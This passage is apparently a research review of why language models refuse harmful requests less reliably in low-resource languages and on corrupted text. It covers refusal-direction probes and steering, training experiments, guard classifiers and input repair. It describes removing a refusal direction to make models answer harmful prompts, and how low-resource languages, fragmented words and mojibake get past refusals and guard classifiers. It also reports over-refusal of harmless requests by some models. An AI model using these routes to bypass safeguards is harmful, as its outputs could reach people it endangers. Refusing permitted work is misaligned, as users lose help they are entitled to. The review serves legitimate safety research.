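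A study that uses a judge model should report how often the judge agrees with native speakers in each language, how often the speakers agree with each other, and whether the judge more often misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Amharic. If the judge catches 90% of them in English and 60% in Amharic, with no false alarms, the measured rates will be 9% and 6%, and the model will appear safer in Amharic. Researchers could correct both rates by having native speakers label a sample of answers to estimate how many harmful ones the judge misses.

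## Studies of how models represent harm and refusal across languages

A native speaker can tell a refusal from a misreading, but cannot tell from the response alone why a model answered a harmful request. The model may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers distinguish these failures by examining the model's internal activity while it processes the request. This requires full access to the model, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models.

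### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that carries information about the token and the text before it. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each of its activations has 3,584 numbers. Most studies read the activation at the end of the prompt because it can reflect the whole request.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the totals are reliably higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, on prompts outside the probe's training data, the activations contain information related to harm. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not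 depend on the threshold, so a probe with an AUC of 1 can still misclassify most prompts if its threshold is badly placed.

### The refusal direction

An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two activations has a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

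r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They calculated r at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then chose the version that had the strongest effect on refusals while changing other behavior little. A probe shows only a correlation, so they tested the direction by changing it. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of one and x is an activation, the two interventions are:

removal: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

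addition: x′ = x + r

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0). Removing r turns a harmful prompt's activation of (6, 3) into (0, 3), and adding r turns a harmless prompt's (1, 3) into (5, 3). The second number stays the same in both cases because r's second number is zero.

When the direction was removed, models answered harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and when it was added, they refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The prompts had not changed, so the direction must have influenced the refusals.

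A single direction is still a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model can't do the task. The formula also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones, so the result may mix a signal of harm with a signal to refuse.

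### Transfer between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated prompts of this kind into 13 languages. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the direction calculated from English prompts sharply increased compliance in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more.

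The effect extended to Yoruba, but less completely. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the English direction raised Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87%. Adding it lowered compliance to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why refusals fail in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese.

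Yoruba does not fit this explanation well. Its score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's, yet the model complied with more than 20 times as many harmful prompts in Yoruba as in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same mismatch. Clear separation, at least as this score measures it, is therefore not enough to produce refusals.

### Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and three more languages: Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia). A dash means the study gives no exact figure for that combination.

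| Language | Compliance | With English direction removed | With English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

Removing the English direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 12.1% to 2.3% in Bashkir and from 8.0% to 0.9% in Tajik. Most refusals in these languages therefore depended on the English direction. The effect looks small only because the model rarely refused in either language before the direction was removed.

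By contrast, removing the direction calculated from Bashkir prompts left English compliance at 6%. It also lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. At the layer used for the test, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. Ivanova concludes that prompts in a language yield a usable direction only if the model already refuses fairly often in that language.

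The lower compliance in Tajik after adding the direction does not show that the model recognized the harm, because the intervention also makes models refuse harmless requests and the study reports its effect only on harmful ones. WildGuard was again the judge, and any response it did not label a refusal counted as compliance, so some of the 92% in Tajik could be misclassified. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the machine translations, but those languages help least with Bashkir.

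### Recognition without refusal

Ifebi and colleagues looked separately for representations of harm and refusal. They trained probes for each language on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, using ordinary translations of the *Minionese* prompts. In the three better-resourced tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. These tiers include Swahili, in which Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUC approached 0.5 in the late layers.

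Invented scores illustrate the two failures. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 10 on its refusal direction.

| Case | Typical harmful score | Typical harmless score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14 | 4 | Refuses harmful prompts only |
| Harm recognized without refusal | 9 | 2 | Refuses neither |
| Harm not recognized | 5 | 5 | Refuses neither |

A probe with its threshold at 6 would sort the prompts in the middle row perfectly, even though the model answers all of them, but no threshold could sort those in the last row. Real cases are less distinct. When Ifebi and colleagues classified each language layer by layer, most results showed both a weaker harm signal and a weaker refusal signal.

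A larger study supports the account in the middle row. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction calculated from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in every language, with an AUC above 0.85 in most. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, and the researchers had to add more of it to maximize refusals.

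The result from Aziz and colleagues covers Yoruba, for which Ifebi and colleagues found almost no harm signal in the late layers. Both findings can be true, because Aziz and colleagues measured the middle layers. The signal could be present there and fade before the model responds.

### What the probes detect

A probe can also get a high AUC by detecting something other than harm. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with unrelated everyday instructions, so the two sets also differed in subject and style. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on a similar comparison. They then used XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The table gives the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B for their probes, which were trained only on English.

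| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The pattern was similar in Aya-Expanse-8B, so the claim that recognition survives in low-resource languages depends partly on an easy test. But translation could explain some of the decline. The harmless prompts in XSTest often depend on a single ambiguous word, and a small translation model produced all the versions. Balani and Panda controlled for how closely a back-translation matched the original, but this check may miss an error in that word. They also read layer 13 for the easy comparison and layer 23 for the hard one, so the difference is not due to the prompts alone. The paper mistakenly describes the 200 harmful prompts as safe, but the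 numbers match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

Ifebi and colleagues also matched each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, but their probes worked well in Swahili, probably because they trained a probe on Swahili itself. A language's activations may encode information about harm along a different direction from the English one, so a refusal mechanism learned in English would not detect it.

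In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found such a mismatch in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English direction appeared in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language. The share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, the exception being Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six combinations it was negative, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

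These results conflict with the high AUC that Aziz and colleagues report for Amharic and Swahili in models from the same families. The studies used different prompts, layers and directions. Until someone varies these one at a time, it is unclear whether either result holds for low-resource languages in general.

### Whether models use the information

Even an accurate probe may detect information that has no effect on the response. A model needs to represent the subject of a request to answer it, so its activations could reveal that a prompt concerns weapons whether or not this influences refusal. Interventions are better evidence of what influences refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that removing their shared direction cut the refusal rate in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. The direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless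 ones therefore also affects refusal, at least in those languages.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. In its middle layers, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel. The researchers took harmful prompts in Indian languages that the model had answered and added the harm direction at each step of the response. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with 4% of harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

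This shows that a stronger harm signal can trigger refusal, but not that a weak signal caused the original failure. In the same model, the direction that distinguished refused from answered prompts was almost perpendicular to the harm direction and grew strongest in the last layers. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the gap between languages arises after the model has detected harm. Sarvam-30B does most of its reasoning in English before it answers in an Indian language, so the result may not apply to models that respond directly.

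Most of the other multilingual studies used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) extended steering with English activations to models with up to 70 billion. None of these studies examined the leading commercial models, so the low rates of harmful responses from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 in African languages could reflect better recognition of harm, a closer link between recognition and refusal, or both.

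### What each failure implies for a remedy

A small correction may be enough to make a model refuse when it already recognizes harm. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to set the threshold of a classifier that reads the model's activations. They then added the shared direction when the classifier labeled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. The average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

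Some results were poor despite the averages. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful prompts after the correction, but also 48.6% of harmless ones. The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier missed the harm in 94% of them. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier detected the harm and the researchers added the direction, but the model still failed, so better detection would not have helped. *HARC* (2026) addresses failures of this kind more directly by proposing training that ties the harm and refusal directions together.

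If the model does not recognize harm in a language, a lower refusal threshold would only make it refuse harmless requests more often. It first has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which probably takes more text in the language as well as safety examples. Balani and Panda suggest testing whether a tokenizer that splits the language into fewer pieces would help. In their data, harm recognition was weaker in languages that were split into more pieces, but with only nine languages they could not separate the effect of splitting from that of scarce training text.

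### Corrupted text

None of these studies covers corrupted encodings. Oppong and colleagues saw badly corrupted Amharic script in Qwen2.5's responses, but the prompts were clean. They warn that heavy fragmentation of Amharic probably distorted their measurements.

The closest evidence comes from David and colleagues' experiments with typos. A typo rotated the activation at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. With around three typos per message, the share of malicious prompts caught by a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell by 12 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 1%. Resetting the probe's threshold did not close the gap. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there reduced the loss to 0.6 points, so the information was still present but the probe had been reading it at the wrong position.

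Mojibake may be harder to handle, because it can damage every word of a Hindi sentence and leave no clean text over which its effect could fade. Probes that combined several positions lost at most 0.5 points when the damage was confined to one place, but about 3.8 when it was spread through the message. Researchers would need to train probes on corrupted prompts as well, including harmless prompts damaged in the same way, to tell whether the probe or the model had failed.

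## Training experiments and input repair

Testing a finished model can show that its refusals fail on some kind of text, but not whether more safety data would have prevented the failure. Experiments that change the training or repair the input come closer to identifying the cause.

### English training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

Some safety training does carry over between languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six open models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *a* and a rejected response *b*, DPO minimizes

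loss = −log σ(β [log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))])

Here π₀ is the probability the model assigned to a response before training, and π is the probability it assigns now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely than before and *b* less likely.

The researchers then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3-8B. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters.

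To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach examined mGPT and found that 36 of its 196,608 units promoted toxic words and became active on toxic prompts. Several promoted words on the same subject in many languages. Turning the 36 units down by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also made the 36 units less active in every language.

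The training worked best in languages that mGPT represents much as it represents English. The researchers measured this similarity by how often a sentence's internal representation was closest to that of its English translation, and it correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages, improved least. The scoring tool covered no low-resource languages, where the training would probably transfer even less well.

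Avoiding toxic words is also easier than refusing, because a model can continue a hateful sentence harmlessly by suppressing a few kinds of word. To refuse, it must recognize a request and decline it.

### Training a model to reason about safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a reasoning model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI first trains the model without safety data. It then generates examples by showing a model the relevant rules alongside each prompt, and removes the rules before fine-tuning so that the model being trained has to recall them. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the rules. OpenAI reports that the method generalizes well to situations outside the training data.

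The announcement's main example is a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request, works out what the user wants and refuses. One example doesn't show how often the model refuses such requests, and the announcement doesn't specify whether the training data contained encoded or non-English prompts. If it did, the refusal may not show generalization. The model's reasoning also treats the disguise as evidence of bad intent, which accidentally damaged text would not provide.

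*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a blog post from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, suggests that a model trained on English reasoning may apply its rules less well when it reasons in another language. The author offers this as an interpretation of experimental results, not as proof.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that ordinary refusal training teaches models superficial shortcuts. It also argues that models already know enough to respond safely to unfamiliar attacks, because the best of several sampled answers is much safer than a single answer. This test can overstate what a model knows. A model that gave unsafe answers at random half the time would have only a 0.4% chance of giving eight unsafe answers out of eight, so it would appear to have the knowledge even if it were only guessing.

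### Equal safety data in ten languages

If a shortage of safety data caused the gap between languages, supplying equal amounts in each should close it. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2-7B, using English safety examples machine-translated into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. The table gives the percentage of on-topic responses that were harmful. Because it excludes irrelevant responses, this figure is close to the harmful rate among prompts the model understood.

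| Version of Llama 2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Supervised training in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |
| Extra multilingual pretraining, then supervised training | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 |

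The gap was small before safety training and grew to 13 points after supervised training on balanced data. Unequal amounts of safety data therefore cannot explain it in this experiment. Training on a single low-resource language did not help either group. (The paper overstates the improvements in high-resource languages by three points each, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.)

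Reinforcement learning gave worse results than supervised training alone in both high-resource and low-resource languages. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, so the language model was learning from almost random rewards in the languages that most needed improvement.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably starts in pretraining, where the model saw little text in these languages. Their most direct test supports this only weakly, because extra multilingual pretraining lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups and so did not shrink the gap.

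Poor translation is another possible cause. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters translated the training examples and the test prompts, and bad Kamba or Igbo translations would have weakened the training even for a model that knew those languages well. The low-resource rates after supervised training are also based on few responses, because only 28% were on topic.

### Refusal training in twelve European languages

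A newer experiment had more success with stronger models and languages with more text. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1-8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They used DPO on pairs of refusals and harmful answers, with different mixtures of languages. The table shows average harmful response rates. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

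| Training data | Examples | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English data alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. The researchers still conclude that it is not enough, which fits the results for the 70B model better than those for the 8B model. Averaged over all twelve languages, the 70B model's rate of harmful answers was 5.12% with English data and 0.47% with balanced data. The 8B model's rate was lower with English data (2.52%) than with balanced data (3.52%).

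The balanced set had twelve times as many examples as the English one, which could explain part of its advantage in the 70B model, but probably not all of it. Training on the six larger languages, with six times as much data as English alone, still left a rate of 5.2% in the smaller languages. Adding the smaller languages doubled the data and brought the rate down to 0.8%.

Another comparison kept the number of examples roughly equal by training the 8B model on one language at a time. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training gave a lower harmful response rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Transfer in the other direction was poor. The model trained on Latvian answered 35% of English requests harmfully.

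After English-only training, the 8B model often replied in a different language from the prompt, and language consistency fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English may be safe but useless to a user who doesn't read English. The study did not measure how often the retrained models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which the researchers tested without retraining, had a similar problem. Its harmful response rate was at most 2% in every language, the lowest of the released models, but it nearly always refused with the same English sentence. It also often refused harmless requests in tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, so general caution may partly explain its low harmful response rate.

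The original Llama models had already learned to refuse in many languages, and removing one direction may have suppressed that behavior without erasing it. Retraining could then restore refusal more easily than it could teach it to a model that had never learned it. This is another reason not to treat these results as evidence that a few thousand examples can teach refusal from scratch.

### Matched prompts in African languages

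Safety data that contains only harmful prompts can teach a model to refuse too much. *AfriGuard* reduces this risk by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones. For each of about 500 local scenarios per language, a model wrote two harmful and two harmless prompts in English. Native speakers labeled the prompts and checked their translations into ten African languages. The test scenarios did not appear in the training data.

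The researchers fine-tuned two small models on this data and a larger synthetic set. One version of the training used only prompts and suitable responses. The other also taught the model to state whether a prompt was safe and name its category.

The simpler training made Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model from Cohere, better at telling harmful from harmless prompts in African languages. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. For AfriqueQwen3.5-4B, a model adapted to African languages, the gain was mainly in English, where the score rose from 41.8% to 82.0%. Both models also moved from incoherent answers toward proper refusals, as judged by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Teaching the labels explicitly helped Tiny Aya Earth but made AfriqueQwen's responses worse, even in English.

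Models that wrote better in African languages generally handled harmful prompts better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety in these languages and 86.2 for language quality, while Llama 3.1-8B scored 32.2 and 8.4. Part of this link comes from the benchmark's scoring, which lowers the safety score of incoherent responses. But Llama scored 76.0 for safety on the English versions of the same prompts, so it could handle many of the scenarios in a language it could read and write.

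Training a model to copy a stronger model's refusals does not reliably make it safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini in several languages, which made them less safe.

### Adding fragmented text to the training data

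In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tested the missing-data explanation for text that is split into unusual pieces but stays in the same language. They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no prompts with deliberately fragmented words, although their search method caught at least 99% of such prompts in a control test. The result does not show what the tested models learned from, since their developers may have used other data.

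The researchers then added fragmented prompts to the training of models from five families, each with four to eight billion parameters, and trained 55 versions in all. With DPO, no setting reliably closed the safety gap when they changed the random seed or the set of training prompts, though they could check this properly in only three families. Supervised training closed the gap in three of the five families, but those models also refused more harmless prompts.

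Li, Liu and Wu call the missing data "necessary but not sufficient". The experiment supports "not sufficient", at least for their method, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Full retraining might work better, although Shen and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in their experiment. It is harder to establish that the data is necessary, because a program that repaired the words before the model read them might close the gap without any fragmented training data.

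The increase in refusals of harmless prompts shows why the mix of harmful and harmless examples in new safety data matters. If every fragmented or garbled example in a training set is harmful, a model can score perfectly by refusing all damaged text. Harmless examples with the same damage would make that shortcut fail. This balance would matter more for damaged text than for a new language, because damage is so easy for a model to detect.

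### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier checks messages separately from the chatbot, so developers can improve it without retraining the chatbot. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) of Repello AI, an AI security company, built one for 100 languages using training data in only 13. They translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged the internal representations that Meta's multilingual model XLM-R produced for each language. They then used an algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups with similar averages. From each group, they picked one or two languages with plenty of data, translated about 30,000 English examples into them and trained the classifier on the translations.

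On translations of six benchmarks, the larger version averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven languages outside its training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. Training on a related language worked about as well as training on the target language. A classifier trained on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 84.7 and 85.6 for classifiers trained on those languages. As with Latvian, transfer in the other direction was weaker. Across 15 languages of the region, the Sindhi-trained classifier averaged 78.0, compared with 85.6 for the Hindi-trained one.

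The averages overstate how well the classifier separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Several of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JailbreakBench's main set is half harmless, so flagging everything would score 67. On this set, the larger version of *CREST* scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, not far above 67. It scored only 56.8 on a set of culturally specific examples that was not machine-translated.

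Many guard classifiers perform poorly in African languages. In *AfriGuard*, nearly half of those tested had F1 scores of 53.1% or less at separating harmful from harmless prompts, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others flagged too many harmless ones. WildGuard's misses also matter for research because several multilingual studies use it as a judge.

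Training on suitable data made a large difference. A fine-tuned model with 270 million parameters performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A program trained to detect refusals had an F1 score above 90 in African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70.

### Repairing the input

Input repair changes the text before a model or guard classifier reads it. If a program restores the clean text exactly, the refusal rate must be the same as for clean text, even without further training. For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a safety gap in Tülu-3-8B with styled letters. Converting those letters back to ordinary ones would remove the part of the gap caused by the letters, but not any part caused by the instructions that came with them. But a rule that repairs one message can damage another.

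| Repair | Text it can restore | Legitimate text it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing special forms of characters | ⓗⓔⓛⓟ → help | 3½ → 31⁄2; 10² → 102 |
| Replacing look-alike letters | "help" with a Cyrillic "е" | Russian сор ("litter") → Latin "cop" |
| Reversing mojibake | क → क | A question about why "Ã©" appears in place of "é" |
| Removing invisible characters | Words with hidden characters inside | Persian words that need an invisible break between letters |

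Unicode defines standard rules, called normalization, for converting different versions of the same text to one form. The mildest forms only make equivalent sequences identical, such as the single character "é" and an "e" followed by a separate accent. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces circled letters, superscripts and fractions with ordinary characters. This would restore styled letters, but it would also change a dose of 3½ tablets to "31⁄2", which could be dangerous. Normalization does not replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, because Unicode treats a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" as different letters. A program needs a separate table for these, and applying it to a whole message would damage ordinary Russian.

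To reverse mojibake, a program converts the characters back to the bytes that represent them in the wrong encoding, then checks whether those bytes are valid UTF-8. The characters "क" pass this check because their bytes are the UTF-8 encoding of क. In a French sentence, "à" followed by a space gives the bytes E0 20, which are not valid UTF-8, so the program leaves the text alone. Longer passages rarely pass by accident, but mojibake that a user quotes on purpose also passes.

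The order of repairs also matters. The French word *fête* becomes "fÃªte" when a program misreads its encoding. If NFKC runs before the encoding is repaired, it changes "ª" to an ordinary "a", and the resulting "fÃate" no longer contains the information needed to recover the word.

Uploaded files are a different problem because the program has the original bytes but may not know their encoding. Detection programs compare the bytes with patterns typical of each encoding and language. This works well for long texts but can fail for short ones, since almost any sequence of bytes is valid in many older encodings. Faults caused by fonts, such as Zawgyi, need their own detector and converter, like the one Facebook built for Burmese. The detector is needed because converting text that was already correct would garble it.

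Developers could limit the damage by giving the chatbot the original message and repairing only a copy for the guard classifier. The classifier could check both versions and flag the message if either looked harmful. This would catch more harmful requests but produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, the two together would wrongly flag between 2% and 4%. The chatbot would still have to read the corrupted text.

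### Translation before checking

Translation into English is the most ambitious form of repair because it could also help with languages that have little safety data. Its benefit depends on how much better the checker works in English. The English prompts in *AfriGuard* are the originals, so a checker's score on them shows roughly what it could achieve with perfect translation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash classified them about 15 percentage points better than the African-language versions, so translation could help it considerably. Translation helps less when a model already does well in a language. For example, the larger version of *CREST* scored 81.8 on prompts in South Asian languages and 84.9 on their English translations.

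Real translation systems perform worst in the languages where they are most needed. They can lose slang, mistake a local term for something harmless, or remove an ambiguity that a native speaker would notice. Translation may also help with mixed-language prompts, but the proposal by Banerjee and colleagues to translate only the risky words has not been tested as a defense.

Krasnodębska and colleagues used a nine-billion-parameter model to translate each request into English and the answer back into the original language. This made the 8B models' answers in the smaller languages more fluent and correct, but helped the 70B models little. The researchers scored only the quality of answers to harmless requests, so the test does not show whether translation made the models refuse harmful requests more often.

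### Whether missing data explains the gap

Missing safety data explains only part of the gap. The strongest evidence that it matters comes from the 70B Llama model, whose harmful response rate in six smaller European languages fell from 9.1% to 0.8% when the training covered them. But a gap of 13 points remained with equal safety data in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, which is the strongest evidence that other factors contribute. Safety data in a language is also not always needed, since the 8B Llama model often learned more from English examples than from examples in the language itself.

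The value of safety data may depend on how well a model already understands the input, which would help explain these results. If a model represents a language much as it represents English, safety training in English may mostly transfer, and a few thousand more examples can close much of the remaining gap. If it barely understands the language, it may learn little from the same examples, and a reward model that also understands the language poorly cannot guide it. However, the experiments differ in their models, languages and methods, so none tests this explanation directly.

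The repairs for fragmented text may have failed because of the training method or a lack of suitable harmless examples. Poor comprehension is a less likely cause, since the models came from families that can usually read English split into unusual pieces.

A direct test would train four versions of one base model: one with extra pretraining text in a low-resource language, one with extra safety data, one with both and one with neither. If only safety data were missing, adding it would close the gap with or without the extra text. If comprehension were the obstacle, safety data would work much better in the version that also had the extra text. The same design would work for mojibake, with damaged text in both the pretraining and safety data, and matched harmless prompts in the safety data. None of the training experiments included mojibake, so it is still unknown whether a model can learn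 to refuse harmful requests in it without also refusing harmless ones.

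## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed products receive corrupted and mixed-script text whether or not anyone has tested them on it. The best-documented case comes from Myanmar, where Facebook reported that a font incompatibility made harmful posts harder to detect. There is less evidence about chatbots, and most of it comes from the safety documents that AI developers publish with new models.

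### Two readings of the same Burmese text

For years, most phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with Zawgyi, a font that uses the same code points as Unicode but gives many of them different meanings. In *Fixing Burmese*, a conference talk on Google's work on the problem, Carr, Hoffman and Swartz (2018) explain that Unicode needs 80 code points for Burmese and leaves others in the same range for languages such as Shan and Mon. Zawgyi uses all 160 for Burmese, so it cannot represent those languages.

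The word မြန်မာ ("Myanmar") shows the difference. Each form has six code points, given here in hexadecimal.

| Encoding | Code points |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019 103C 1014 103A 1019 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B 1019 1014 1039 1019 102C |

The consonants (1019 for "m" and 1014 for "n") and the final vowel (102C) have the same code points in Zawgyi and Unicode. Zawgyi stores the sign for "r" before the first consonant, where it appears on the page, and uses code point 103B, which in Unicode is the sign for "y". The mark that silences the vowel after "n" is 1039 in Zawgyi, but in Unicode 1039 stacks the next consonant underneath. A program that reads Zawgyi text as Unicode will therefore show a misplaced "y" and put the second "m" below the "n".

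The bytes don't indicate which reading is right. Both versions are valid UTF-8, so the validity check that helps programs reverse ordinary mojibake can't distinguish them.

The Zawgyi encoding was the normal way to write Burmese. Su wrote in *Update on Myanmar*, a Facebook announcement from August 2018, that over 90% of the country's phones used it. In mid-2017, Google's detector classed 78.7% of Burmese search queries as strongly Zawgyi, 0.9% as strongly Unicode and the other 20.5% as uncertain. Google indexed pages in Unicode, so most queries did not match the text users were looking for. A search for the country's name returned about 3 million results in Unicode and 100,000 in Zawgyi.

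### How the detector estimates the encoding

Google first used handwritten rules to detect Zawgyi. These often mistook Mon and Shan for Zawgyi, and the converter then garbled text that had been correct. Carr and colleagues replaced the rules with a statistical model that looks at each pair of neighboring code points and compares how often the second follows the first in each encoding:

score = sum of log [P(next | current, Unicode) / P(next | current, Zawgyi)]

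A pair that is more common in Unicode text raises the score, and one that is more common in Zawgyi lowers it. If the two encodings are equally likely at the outset, the score converts to a probability:

P(Zawgyi) = 1 / (1 + e^score)

One of the talk's examples scores −24.0, which makes Zawgyi almost certain. Another scores +10.7, which makes it almost impossible.

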